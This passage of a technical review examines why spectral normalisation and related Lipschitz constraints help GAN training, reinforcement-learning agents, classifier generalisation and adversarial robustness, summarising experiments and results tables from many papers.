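Miyato and colleagues interpret the subtracted term as a penalty that keeps the layer from becoming too sensitive in its top singular direction. The term also makes the gradient perpendicular to $W$ when both are treated as vectors. The gradient must be perpendicular because multiplying $W$ by a positive constant leaves $\bar W$ unchanged, so the objective has no slope along $W$. The factor $1/\sigma(W)$ shrinks the gradient as $W$ grows, and a later explanation from reinforcement learning relies on this factor.

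### Rank and image quality

Miyato and colleagues argued that spectral normalisation should work better than other methods that limit a layer's spectral norm, because it lets the layer pass on more features of its input. Weight normalisation, for instance, rescales each row of the weight matrix to length 1, so the squared singular values of a matrix with $d$ rows add up to $d$. A discriminator does better if it can magnify the differences between real and generated images, and such a matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $\sqrt d$. It reaches this maximum only if every singular value except the largest is zero, in which case the layer passes on a single feature. Weight clipping has the same defect. Spectral normalisation limits only the largest singular value, so the others can be just as large.

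The trained discriminators were consistent with this argument. With weight clipping or weight normalisation, a few singular values dominated in the first five layers, while spectral normalisation left the singular values spread much more evenly. Spectral normalisation also differs from orthonormal regularisation, which pushes all singular values towards 1 whether or not the features are useful. When Miyato and colleagues widened the discriminator's last layers, performance fell with orthonormal regularisation but not with spectral normalisation.

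They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 using the same convolutional design. Besides the Inception score, they used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of an image classifier's internal features on real and generated images. A lower FID is better.

| Method applied to the discriminator | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 |
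| Gradient penalty, Wasserstein loss | 6.68 | 40.2 |
| Weight normalisation | 6.84 | 34.7 |
| Gradient penalty, standard loss | 6.93 | 37.7 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 7.40 | 29.0 |
| Spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 |

Spectral normalisation and orthonormal regularisation were practically tied here. On STL-10, a more varied set of photographs, orthonormal regularisation scored higher after the same number of updates (8.56 to 8.28), and the two were level after twice as many. Spectral normalisation did clearly better in a larger network with residual connections, where its score of 8.22 on CIFAR-10 beat the 7.86 of Gulrajani and colleagues. It was also less sensitive to tuning. It still worked in the three optimiser settings with a learning rate of 0.001, where the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty failed to train well. On all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, discriminators with no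 normalisation collapsed early, while the spectrally normalised one kept improving.

The method's inventors made these comparisons themselves. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) ran a broader comparison in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, using three image collections, three losses, two network designs and an automated search for good training settings. Spectral normalisation and the gradient penalty both beat an unregularised discriminator, but neither fully removed the instability. They differed mainly in how much tuning they needed. In one experiment, the gradient penalty needed at least six settings to be tried to get an FID below 100, while spectral normalisation got a better result with two. The penalty improved with longer training and with five discriminator updates per generator update. Kurach and colleagues recommend spectral normalisation as the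 more practical choice, which is a weaker claim than saying it produces the best images.

### The norm of a kernel and the norm of its convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights (the kernel) across the image. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a very large matrix with the same few weights repeated in every row, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of that matrix. Miyato and colleagues instead reshaped the kernel into a much smaller matrix, with one row per output channel and one column for each weight that feeds that channel, and divided the kernel by the spectral norm of this smaller matrix.

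The two norms can differ considerably. For example, suppose a 3 by 3 kernel has one input channel, one output channel and every weight equal to 1. The reshaped matrix is a single row of nine ones, whose norm is 3. But the convolution turns a uniform image of brightness 1 into one of brightness 9 (ignoring the borders), so its norm is 9. After the popular normalisation, every weight is 1/3 and the layer can still triple its input. Miyato and colleagues note in a footnote that the two norms differ by a fixed factor.

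*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2021) compared the popular version with a strict one that divides by the norm of the convolution itself. The strict version did clearly worse on CIFAR-10, and its gradients vanished during training, though it should have done at least as well if control of the Lipschitz constant were the whole explanation. When Lin and colleagues multiplied all its normalised weights by 1.75, it matched the popular version in Inception score, gradient size and weight variance. In a seven-layer network, a factor of 1.75 per layer raises the product bound from 1 to about 50, so the discriminator that trained well had a much looser limit.

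### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Lin and colleagues attribute the success of spectral normalisation to its effect on the gradient with respect to the weights, which the optimiser uses. A Lipschitz constraint on the discriminator limits only the gradient with respect to the input.

They first prove that the weight gradients cannot explode. Suppose every layer has spectral norm at most 1, the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, and there are no added constants. The gradient for the weights of layer $t$ is the product of two vectors: the input that reaches the layer, and the signal that returns to it from the output during backpropagation. The first is no longer than the original input $x$, because no earlier layer stretches anything, and the second has length at most 1 for the same reason. Therefore

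$$\|\nabla_{W_t}D(x)\|_F\le\|x\|,\qquad \|\nabla_{\theta}D(x)\|\le\sqrt{L}\,\|x\|,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ is the number of layers and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The bound is for gradients with respect to the normalised weights, and Lin and colleagues extend it to the raw weights separately. In a GAN trained on handwritten digits, some layers had extremely large gradients without spectral normalisation, and with it all of them stayed under the bound.

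Part of this argument concerns the relative size of the layers' weights. Multiplying one layer's weights by 4 and dividing another's by 4 leaves a ReLU network's function, and so its Lipschitz constant, unchanged. But it divides the first layer's gradient by 4 and multiplies the second's by 4. If both gradients had length 1 before, their combined length rises from 1.41 to 4.01. Lin and colleagues prove, for a class of discriminators that their trained networks roughly belong to, that the combined length is smallest when all layers have equal spectral norms, as they do under spectral normalisation.

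The effect on vanishing gradients is the more surprising half of the explanation, since an upper limit on the weights does not obviously prevent them. Gradients vanish if the weights are too large, because the final nonlinear function or the loss becomes flat, and also if the weights are too small, because the gradient shrinks at every layer as it passes backwards. A standard remedy from the 1990s, LeCun initialisation, draws the starting weights at random with variance $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs to each unit. If each input has variance 1, their weighted sum also has variance 1, so the signal keeps the same scale from layer to layer.

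Spectral normalisation gives the weights nearly the same variance. For an $m$ by $n$ matrix $A$ with independent random entries, drawn from a distribution symmetric about zero, Lin and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{a_{ij}}{\sigma(A)}\right)\le\frac{1}{\max(m,n)}.$$

The squared entries of an $m \times n$ matrix have the same sum as its squared singular values. There are at most $\min(m,n)$ singular values, and after normalisation none exceeds 1, so the $mn$ squared entries sum to at most $\min(m,n)$ and average at most $1/\max(m,n)$. For Gaussian entries, Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound that differs from this only by a logarithmic factor, so the weights don't become much too small either.

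This explains why normalising by the norm of the reshaped kernel works. In the usual designs, the longer side of the reshaped matrix is the number of inputs to each unit, so the normalised weights happen to have roughly the variance that LeCun recommended. The theorem does not apply to the full matrix of the convolution, because that matrix repeats its entries. Its norm is also at least as large as that of the reshaped kernel, so dividing by it leaves smaller weights. The shrinkage compounds over the layers, so normalising by the full matrix needs a correction factor such as 1.75.

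The theorem covers only random weights, as at the start of training. The evidence for the rest of training comes from measurements on a CIFAR-10 discriminator. With spectral normalisation, the variance of every layer's weights stayed near or below the theoretical limit throughout, while without it the variance rose and the gradients shrank.

Lin and colleagues used the explanation to design a better method. Xavier initialisation, a successor to LeCun's, chooses a variance that suits both the forward signal and the backpropagated gradients. To imitate it, they reshaped each kernel into two matrices, one with a row per output channel and one with a row per input channel, and divided the kernel by the average of the two spectral norms. They also multiplied the weights by an adjustable constant. They named the combination bidirectional scaled spectral normalisation and tested each part separately.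 The table gives the FID on four image datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular version | 31.43 | 44.35 | 9.43 | 75.06 |
| Popular version, scaled | 29.31 | 43.52 | 8.50 | 73.21 |
| Two-way version | 26.94 | 42.98 | 9.05 | 265.20 |
| Two-way version, scaled | 26.94 | 42.90 | 9.05 | 69.04 |

The full method, which combines bidirectional normalisation with scaling, outperforms standard spectral normalisation on all four datasets. On ImageNet, bidirectional normalisation without scaling suffered from vanishing gradients and produced very poor images. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, adding scaling to standard spectral normalisation helped more than switching to bidirectional normalisation. The improved method is less convenient than the original because users have to search for the right scale, which the theory does not provide. Lin and colleagues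 found two separate ranges of scale that worked well but could not explain why.

Lin and colleagues' explanation of why the strict version fails is convincing, because a single constant fixes it. Their explanation of why spectral normalisation outperforms the alternatives is less complete, because weight normalisation and orthogonal regularisation also bound the gradient but did worse in earlier comparisons. The analysis also uses nothing specific to GANs, though GANs seem to benefit from the method more than other networks do. Lin and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that other factors may contribute.

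### Reinforcement learning and the size of the step

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Many agents use a value network, which estimates the total future reward of each possible action in the current situation. The network's training targets include its own estimates for the next situation, so the targets change as it learns, much as a discriminator's task changes when the generator does.

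Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021), in *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to agents that play 54 Atari games. They normalised only the layer before the output and changed nothing else. On a scale where 100 is a human player's score, this raised the C51 agent's average from 779 to 1,073 and its median from 182 to 248. Rainbow, which adds five further improvements to C51, had an average of 855 and a median of 227.

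A smoother value network does not explain the gain. A good value function need not be smooth. In Pong, for example, a small difference in the paddle's position can decide the point when the ball is near. Normalising too many layers made the agents worse. Gogianu and colleagues also trained 2,400 agents on simplified versions of the games and measured the largest gradient of each value network with respect to its input. This gradient was strongly linked to performance in one game but not in another, and normalised networks were often less smooth than ordinary ones while playing better. A carefully tuned gradient penalty usually hurt performance and at best made no difference.

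They then looked at Adam, the most common optimiser. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of the gradient and another, $\hat s$, of its square, and its step is $\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat s}+\epsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ a small constant. Let $\rho$ be the product of the spectral norms of the normalised layers. One effect of normalisation is to divide the gradient by $\rho$. If $\rho$ changes slowly, the step becomes

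$$\eta\,\frac{\hat m/\rho}{\sqrt{\hat s}/\rho+\epsilon}=\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat s}+\rho\,\epsilon}.$$

Without $\epsilon$, the factor would cancel out of Adam's step. With $\epsilon$, its effect increases as the weights grow. If $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat s}$ are both 0.001 and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, the step is $0.91\eta$ when $\rho=1$, $0.5\eta$ when $\rho=10$ and $0.09\eta$ when $\rho=100$. Normalisation thus acts as a schedule that gradually shortens Adam's steps and makes them more like those of plain gradient descent with momentum.

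To test this, Gogianu and colleagues left the network unnormalised and only divided its gradients by $\rho$ before passing them to Adam. This recovered the gain from spectral normalisation on the simplified games. It helped even when $\rho$ included every hidden layer, although networks with spectral normalisation on all those layers fail to train. Multiplying $\epsilon$ by $\rho$ worked about as well. The experiment is more decisive than anything in the GAN literature described so far, because it keeps the change in the optimiser and removes the constraint on the function. But it tested only one kind of agent, and the schedule depends on the optimiser. In smaller tests, spectral normalisation helped less with RMSProp, an older alternative to Adam.

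A month later, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*, did attribute a similar gain to smoothness. They studied actor-critic agents, in which one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) rates them, and the actor learns from gradients that pass through the critic. When they replaced the usual small networks with deeper residual ones, performance often collapsed. The critic's training loss rose, whereas overfitting would have lowered it, and the gradients grew and spiked. Spectral normalisation stabilised the deep networks. On a simulated walking task, one agent scored 477 with the small network, 6 with the deep one and 740 with the deep one normalised.

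Bjorck and colleagues argue that a critic with a bounded Lipschitz constant passes bounded gradients to the actor, as a discriminator does to a generator. This is plausible because the actor depends on the critic's gradient with respect to its input, which was not true of the Atari agents. But they left the first and last layers unnormalised, so their bound does not limit the Lipschitz constant of the networks they trained. They also did not test a change to the optimiser alone. Their results show that normalisation cures the instability, but not which of its effects is responsible.

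The 2023 thesis *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* returns to GANs and applies the optimisation account to them. It reports that a normalised discriminator avoids regions where the gradient is very small or very large, which agrees with Lin and colleagues. It also reports that the effect depends on the optimiser's settings.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

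Spectral normalisation has had mixed results in recent work on reinforcement learning. *Balancing Expressivity and Robustness* (2025) normalised both actor and critic and found a noticeable gain for networks with an unusual, trainable activation function. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) trains an agent from demonstrations using a discriminator. Normalising the discriminator appeared to help, and normalising the value network made no noticeable difference, but neither result was rigorously tested.

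*Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports that normalising the critic of a standard actor-critic agent lowered its score from 228 to −970 on a simulated landing task and from 4,834 to 14 on a walking task. The paper proves that the sensitivity of the best action to the agent's situation is at most $M/\mu$, where $M$ limits how quickly the critic's gradient with respect to the action changes with the situation, and $\mu$ measures how sharply the critic's rating falls off around the best action. Normalisation reduced $M$ from 990 to 0.1 on the landing task, but the paper argues that it also flattened the critic's ratings around the best action, leaving the actor almost nothing to learn from. Bjorck and colleagues may have had different results because their critics had residual connections and two unconstrained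 layers.

Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, criticise limiting only the largest singular value, which Miyato and colleagues had counted as an advantage. Such a limit allows a layer to keep many features but does not force it to. As a network trains on one task after another, its smaller singular values can shrink towards zero. Signals in those directions then barely get through, and the network is slow to learn anything that needs them. For a simplified two-layer network, Kastner and colleagues prove that this delay in learning grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. Their remedy periodically resets every singular value to between $1/c$ and $c$, with $c$ equal to 2 or 4. On five sequences of image tasks, it beat every rival method they tried, including a penalty on the largest singular value, but they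 did not test spectral normalisation itself.

The optimisation account has become a working assumption. *Modeling quantum neural network gradient with reinforcement learning* (2026) justifies spectral normalisation on the grounds that it multiplies Adam's $\epsilon$ by a growing factor. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) controls weight size by another method and judges success by whether gradient sizes and effective learning rates stay steady during training.

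In one use of spectral normalisation, the Lipschitz bound is still the purpose. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) normalises a humanoid robot's actor network to limit how abruptly its commands change with its sensor readings. The paper directly checks the input gradient, the quantity that matters here, during training.

Elsewhere, the explanation with the best experimental support concerns the optimiser, and it gives no reason to expect resistance to altered inputs. Gogianu and colleagues obtained the training benefit with a network that had no Lipschitz constraint, so an adversary could exploit any directions in which its output still changed steeply after training. In GANs, too, the version of spectral normalisation that works without tuning lets each convolution stretch its input by a factor of more than 1.

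## Training experiments on image classifiers

Researchers first tested the other two predicted benefits, better accuracy on new data and resistance to adversarial attacks, on image classifiers. They usually train the same network with and without a constraint and compare the results. The best-known experiments date from 2017 to 2021, and later work has revised most of their findings.

### Accuracy on new data

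Yoshida and Miyato penalised the squared spectral norm of every weight matrix by adding

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell}\sigma(W_\ell)^2,\qquad \lambda=0.01,$$

to the training loss. This term shrinks a matrix only in its top singular direction. Weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of all squared weights, shrinks every direction, and Yoshida and Miyato argued that it can destroy useful information about the input. They trained four pairs of network and dataset, with batches of 64 images per step and with batches of 4,096. Large batches let many processors share the work, but they usually lower accuracy on new data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

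| Network and data | Batch size | No penalty | Weight decay | Spectral-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 64 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 85.8 | 86.3 | 88.5 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 62.6 | 67.2 | 66.9 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 59.7 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 64 | 67.5 | 71.8 | 70.9 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 4,096 | 63.9 | 67.1 | 69.7 |
| DenseNet, STL-10 | 64 | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
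| DenseNet, STL-10 | 4,096 | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.7 |

With large batches, the spectral-norm penalty gave the highest test accuracy in every comparison, 0.8 to 2.6 points above weight decay. With small batches, weight decay was slightly better on CIFAR-100. The penalty also reduced the generalisation gap, most clearly for DenseNet on CIFAR-100 with large batches, where it was 5.1 points, compared with 11.1 with weight decay and 23.5 with no penalty.

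Yoshida and Miyato attributed the gain to lower sensitivity to the input. As evidence, they showed that the gradient of the loss with respect to test images grew during training, along with the gap, while the gradient with respect to training images shrank. But this gradient depends on both sensitivity and error. By the chain rule it equals $J^{\top}(p-y)$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the scores with respect to the input, $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ marks the correct class. The factor $p-y$ is close to zero for images the network classifies correctly with confidence and large for images it gets badly wrong. A network that memorises its training images would therefore produce the same pattern even if $J$ never changed. Yoshida and Miyato asked for a theoretical account of why the penalty helps.

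Gouk and colleagues used a hard limit instead. After every training step they replaced each weight matrix by

$$\frac{W}{\max\!\big(1,\ \|W\|_p/\lambda\big)},$$

which leaves the matrix alone if its norm is below $\lambda$ and otherwise scales it down to $\lambda$. They tried the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the infinity-norm. The table shows their results with the 2-norm, again as test accuracy in per cent. The wide residual networks use batch normalisation throughout.

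| Method | VGG19, CIFAR-10 | VGG19, CIFAR-100 | Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | Wide residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 88.39 | 56.14 | 95.33 | 78.30 |
| Penalty of Yoshida and Miyato | 87.30 | 56.21 | 95.58 | 78.26 |
| Hard limit | 88.98 | 57.51 | 95.64 | 78.98 |
| Batch normalisation | 90.45 | 64.17 | – | – |
| Batch normalisation and hard limit | 93.25 | 70.19 | – | – |

On its own, the hard limit on the Lipschitz constant raised accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding it to batch normalisation in VGG19 raised accuracy by 2.8 and 6.0 points. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty did worse than the hard limit in every such comparison, and it stopped a wide residual network from learning on a dataset of house numbers (9.09% accuracy). However, researchers with a competing method ran these experiments, and the penalty may have needed different settings.

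These gains probably did not come from a small Lipschitz constant. The limit for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 was $\lambda=4$ per layer, so the product bound for nineteen layers was $4^{19}$, about 270 billion, which excludes almost no function a classifier might need to compute.

Gouk and colleagues state in their introduction that the generalisation gap is very small when $\lambda$ is small and widens as $\lambda$ grows. When they varied $\lambda$, they reported only validation accuracy, which with the 2-norm first rises and then falls. This is consistent with their claim but does not measure the gap. Their toy problem illustrates the idea better. They fitted networks to 1,000 points of $\sin x+\frac15\cos 19x$, a slow wave with a fast ripple on it. For a range of $\lambda$, the networks learned the wave and ignored the ripple. With $\lambda=1$, the networks failed to fit even the wave, although the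 sine function is 1-Lipschitz. Gouk and colleagues attributed this to the optimiser, but the weakness that Anil and colleagues later proved for norm-limited ReLU networks probably also contributes.

Later work supports a modest gain in accuracy that is not specific to the spectral norm. Liang and Huang (2021), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, trained four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods of shrinking layer norms, and most settings of moderate strength raised accuracy. The largest gain, from 91.8% to 94.4%, came from ordinary weight decay. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) aims only to bring constrained networks within one percentage point of the unconstrained baseline's accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a smaller Lipschitz bound.

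### Parseval networks

The networks of Cisse and colleagues have weight matrices that are nearly orthogonal. The name comes from Parseval tight frames, which extend orthogonality to matrices that are not square. The penalty for each layer is

$$R_\beta(W)=\frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^{\top}W-I\|^2,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Minimising this fully after every training step would be slow, so Cisse and colleagues take a single small step towards the minimum:

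$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^{\top}W.$$

The update keeps the singular directions of $W$ and moves each singular value $s$ to $s+\beta s(1-s^2)$. With $\beta=0.0003$, the value used in the CIFAR experiments, a singular value of 2 drops to 1.9982 in one step. Over many thousands of steps, these small changes keep the singular values close to 1. The update also raises singular values below 1, which a penalty on the spectral norm does not do.

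Residual connections need separate treatment, because the sum of two 1-Lipschitz functions can have a Lipschitz constant of 2. Parseval networks replace the sum with a weighted average whose weights are learned, non-negative and add up to 1. Only weight decay is applied to the final layer, so the network as a whole is not 1-Lipschitz.

Cisse and colleagues compared 28-layer wide residual networks with and without these changes. The ordinary networks used weight decay, batch normalisation and dropout (which switches off random units during training). They attacked the networks with the fast gradient sign method, a one-step method from Goodfellow and colleagues. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the attack size is the length of the change to the image as a share of the image's length.

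| Network | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, 1% | CIFAR-10, 2.2% | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, 1% | CIFAR-100, 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.63 | 76.62 | 67.21 | 79.70 | 44.62 | 34.49 |
| Parseval | 96.28 | 81.76 | 69.10 | 80.72 | 55.41 | 41.19 |
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 95.49 | 86.75 | 84.87 | 79.23 | 56.71 | 51.78 |
| Parseval, adversarial training | 96.08 | 86.89 | 84.53 | 80.19 | 58.86 | 39.56 |

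Parseval networks were slightly more accurate on clean images and clearly more accurate under small attacks. Against the larger attack on CIFAR-10, they gained 1.9 points, while adversarial training gained 17.7. Combining the two methods raised accuracy in some columns of the results table and lowered it in others, by 12 points in the last column.

A one-step attack is a weak test because it follows the gradient at the original image, which can be tiny or misleading even when a small change to the image would fool the network. Researchers call this gradient masking, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that it inflated the reported robustness of many early defences. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) measured the effect in an ordinary classifier in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. A ten-step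 attack failed on 0.25% of ImageNet photographs, and the size of the loss gradient averaged 0.03 on those, against about 3,000 on the others. AutoAttack, a set of varied attacks that needs no tuning and has been the standard test since 2020, fooled the network on every photograph.

Cisse and colleagues argued that the one-step attack realistically models an attacker who does not know the network, since such examples often transfer between networks, but this is only a limited threat. Liang and Huang observe that robustness gains in the Parseval results are mostly slight, and that there are some losses. They also ran AutoAttack on a later network with exactly orthogonal convolutions. It kept 8.4% accuracy when the attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255, compared with 59.5% for the best adversarially trained networks of the time. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*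 (2025) still repeats the original claims for Parseval networks.

Cisse and colleagues also found that Parseval networks trained faster. They guessed that well-conditioned weight matrices were the cause and left the question to future work.

### Why adversarial training resembles a gradient penalty

Other experiments penalise the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced the technique in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. They called it double backpropagation because training first computes the input gradient and then differentiates through that calculation to shrink it. After the discovery of adversarial examples, several groups revived the method as a defence against them.

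The penalty has a close connection with adversarial training. Let $\ell(x)$ be the loss at input $x$, and suppose an attacker may add any change $\delta$ of length at most $\epsilon$. For small changes,

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)+O(\epsilon^2).$$

The attacker wants the largest possible value of $\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)$. If the limit is on the 2-norm, the best $\delta$ points along the gradient, and the product is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's 2-norm. If the limit is on the infinity-norm, the best choice moves every coordinate by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign, and the product is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's 1-norm. In both cases

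$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\approx\ell(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*,$$

where the star marks the norm that goes with the attacker's limit (the dual norm). For a gradient of $(3,-4)$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, an attacker limited in the infinity-norm can raise the loss by about 0.7, and one limited in the 2-norm by about 0.5.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, averaged over the training images, and a gradient penalty minimises the right-hand side. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) points out that Ross and Doshi-Velez missed this connection when they revived double backpropagation. Other work had used the connection in 2015 but had not compared the two methods experimentally, as the 2018 paper did.

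*Lipschitz Regularized Deep Neural Networks Generalize and Are Adversarially Robust* (Finlay, Calder and colleagues, 2018) combines two penalties. The first, with weight $\epsilon$, penalizes the average length of the loss gradient over a batch of images. The second, with weight $\lambda$, penalizes the largest length in the batch, which stands in for the Lipschitz constant. The table shows results for a residual network on CIFAR-10. The median distance is the smallest change, in the 2-norm, needed to fool the network on half of the test images.

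| Training | Error, no attack (%) | Median distance | Error when each pixel may change by 8/255 (%) | Largest loss gradient on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.07 | 0.09 | 100 | 85.2 |
| Average penalty, $\epsilon=0.01$ | 3.58 | 0.30 | 98.3 | 32.1 |
| The same, plus maximum penalty, $\lambda=0.1$ | 4.13 | 0.31 | 98.1 | 4.1 |
| Average $\epsilon=0.1$, maximum $\lambda=1$ | 5.98 | 0.52 | 93.7 | 18.5 |

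The penalties made attacks in the 2-norm several times harder and reduced clean accuracy only slightly. Changes of up to 8/255 per pixel still defeated nearly every network, while the adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues had an error of 54.2% under such changes but a higher clean error, 12.8%. The comparison reversed under a 2-norm attack, where that network failed on roughly 90% of images and the strongest penalised network failed on 36.1%.

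The second and third rows of the table fit poorly with the Lipschitz explanation. Adding the maximum penalty cut the largest observed gradient from 32.1 to 4.1, but the median distance rose only from 0.30 to 0.31. Robustness on typical images evidently did not depend on the largest gradient in the sample. However, that gradient is not the Lipschitz constant, and Finlay and colleagues warn that the largest gradient over the training data can grossly underestimate the constant.

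### Where the approximation fails

The first-order formula doesn't account for how the gradient changes inside the attacker's ball. For example, the one-input loss $\ell(u)=100\max(0,u-0.01)$ has zero gradient at $u=0$, so a gradient penalty there is also zero. But an attacker who can move $u$ by 0.03 raises the loss to 2. In a ReLU network the gradient changes abruptly wherever a unit switches on or off, and a larger ball contains more of these changes.

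*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2020) makes the connection between adversarial training and operator norm regularization exact for a particular case. If the ball around $x$ is so small that no ReLU switches inside it, the network is linear there, so $f(x+\delta)=f(x)+J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at $x$. An attacker who tries to move the scores as far as possible then maximises $\|J\delta\|_q$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$. The maximum is $\epsilon$ times the operator norm of $J$, which is the largest factor by which $J$ can stretch a vector, with the input measured in the $p$-norm and the output in the $q$-norm. When both are the 2-norm, this is $\epsilon$ times the spectral norm of $J$.

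The usual strong attack, projected gradient ascent, increases the loss over several steps and projects the image back into the ball whenever it leaves. Each step multiplies a vector by $J$ and then by $J^{\top}$, as in power iteration, which Miyato and colleagues use to estimate the norm of a weight matrix. Roth and colleagues prove that the two procedures become the same as the attack's step size goes to infinity, so adversarial training is then equivalent to penalising the operator norm of $J$ at each training image. The theorem covers attacks that push the scores away from their clean values, but ordinary adversarial training usually attacks the classification loss.

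Researchers adopted adversarial training years before this explanation appeared. It also accounts for the weakness of gradient penalties and one-step attacks. Both amount to a single round of power iteration, so they can miss the direction in which the network stretches its input most.

Roth and colleagues tested the theorem on CIFAR-10 with a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network. They tuned the strength of each penalty so that the regularised networks matched the adversarially trained one's accuracy on clean images, and then attacked them with ten steps of gradient ascent. A penalty on the spectral norm of $J$ at the training images gave the same robustness as adversarial training. Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on the weight matrices had almost no effect on the singular values of $J$ and did not make the network substantially more robust. Computing its spectral norms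 with ten rounds of power iteration instead of one made no difference.

Roth and colleagues argue that a good robust classifier is nearly flat around the images of each class and steep in the empty space between classes. A global penalty discourages this harmless steepness, while a penalty at the data acts where attacks happen. In their measurements, the linear approximation held across the whole ball used in training, both for the adversarially trained network and for the one with the penalty on $J$, so the theorem describes practice better than its assumption of a tiny ball suggests.

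Gradient penalties worked better once researchers replaced ReLU with smooth activation functions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the 1-norm of the loss gradient in a Swin Transformer, which uses smooth activations, and tested it on ImageNet using AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. It reached 51.58% accuracy under attack and 77.78% on clean images, compared with 56.12% and 77.20% for the best adversarial training, and 0% and 84.19% for ordinary training. Training with the penalty took about 60% as much computation as adversarial training and used no attacked images.

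They then changed only the nonlinear function in a ResNet-50 and trained it both ways. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Nonlinear function | Gradient penalty, clean | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU (smooth) | 60.34 | 30.00 | 59.34 | 32.64 |
| SiLU (smooth) | 61.84 | 30.58 | 60.58 | 33.40 |

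With ReLU, the penalised network could not learn to classify even clean images, so the problem was optimisation. The penalty's gradient depends on how the input gradient changes with the weights, and in a ReLU network the input gradient changes partly in jumps. Adam-style optimisers and a very small initial learning rate were also necessary, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts may have done poorly without them. Their result contradicts the common belief that gradient penalties are far worse than adversarial training, at least for smooth networks and attacks of this size. Under larger attacks, the gap with adversarial training grew but stayed below ten points.

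### Do large layer norms hurt?

Liang and Huang dispute the reasoning behind Parseval networks and spectral-norm penalties. According to that reasoning, large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, which makes the local constant near the data large, which lets small changes to the input alter the answer. Liang and Huang show that the first two steps can fail. A network that multiplies its input by a large number, applies ReLU, multiplies by a large negative number and applies ReLU again always outputs zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 however large its layer norms are. They also prove that if images of different classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, there are networks with arbitrarily large global constants that resist every change of size $\epsilon$, because the steep parts can lie between the classes.

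The experiment used four methods to shrink the layer norms of four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10: weight decay, clipping of singular values, and new penalties on the 1-norm and the infinity-norm of each layer. It tested the networks against AutoAttack. With every method, accuracy under attack was close to zero at perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255 per pixel, so the reported results use 1/255. The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack, for no constraint and for the strongest setting of three of the methods.

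| Network | No constraint | Weight decay | Singular values clipped at 0.5 | Infinity-norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 90.4 / 60.2 | 91.6 / 56.3 | 87.6 / 48.8 | 91.8 / 56.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2 / 37.0 | 94.3 / 28.2 | 93.6 / 35.2 | 93.0 / 20.0 |
| SENet-18 | 93.1 / 35.7 | 94.2 / 23.5 | 93.8 / 30.5 | 93.0 / 28.6 |
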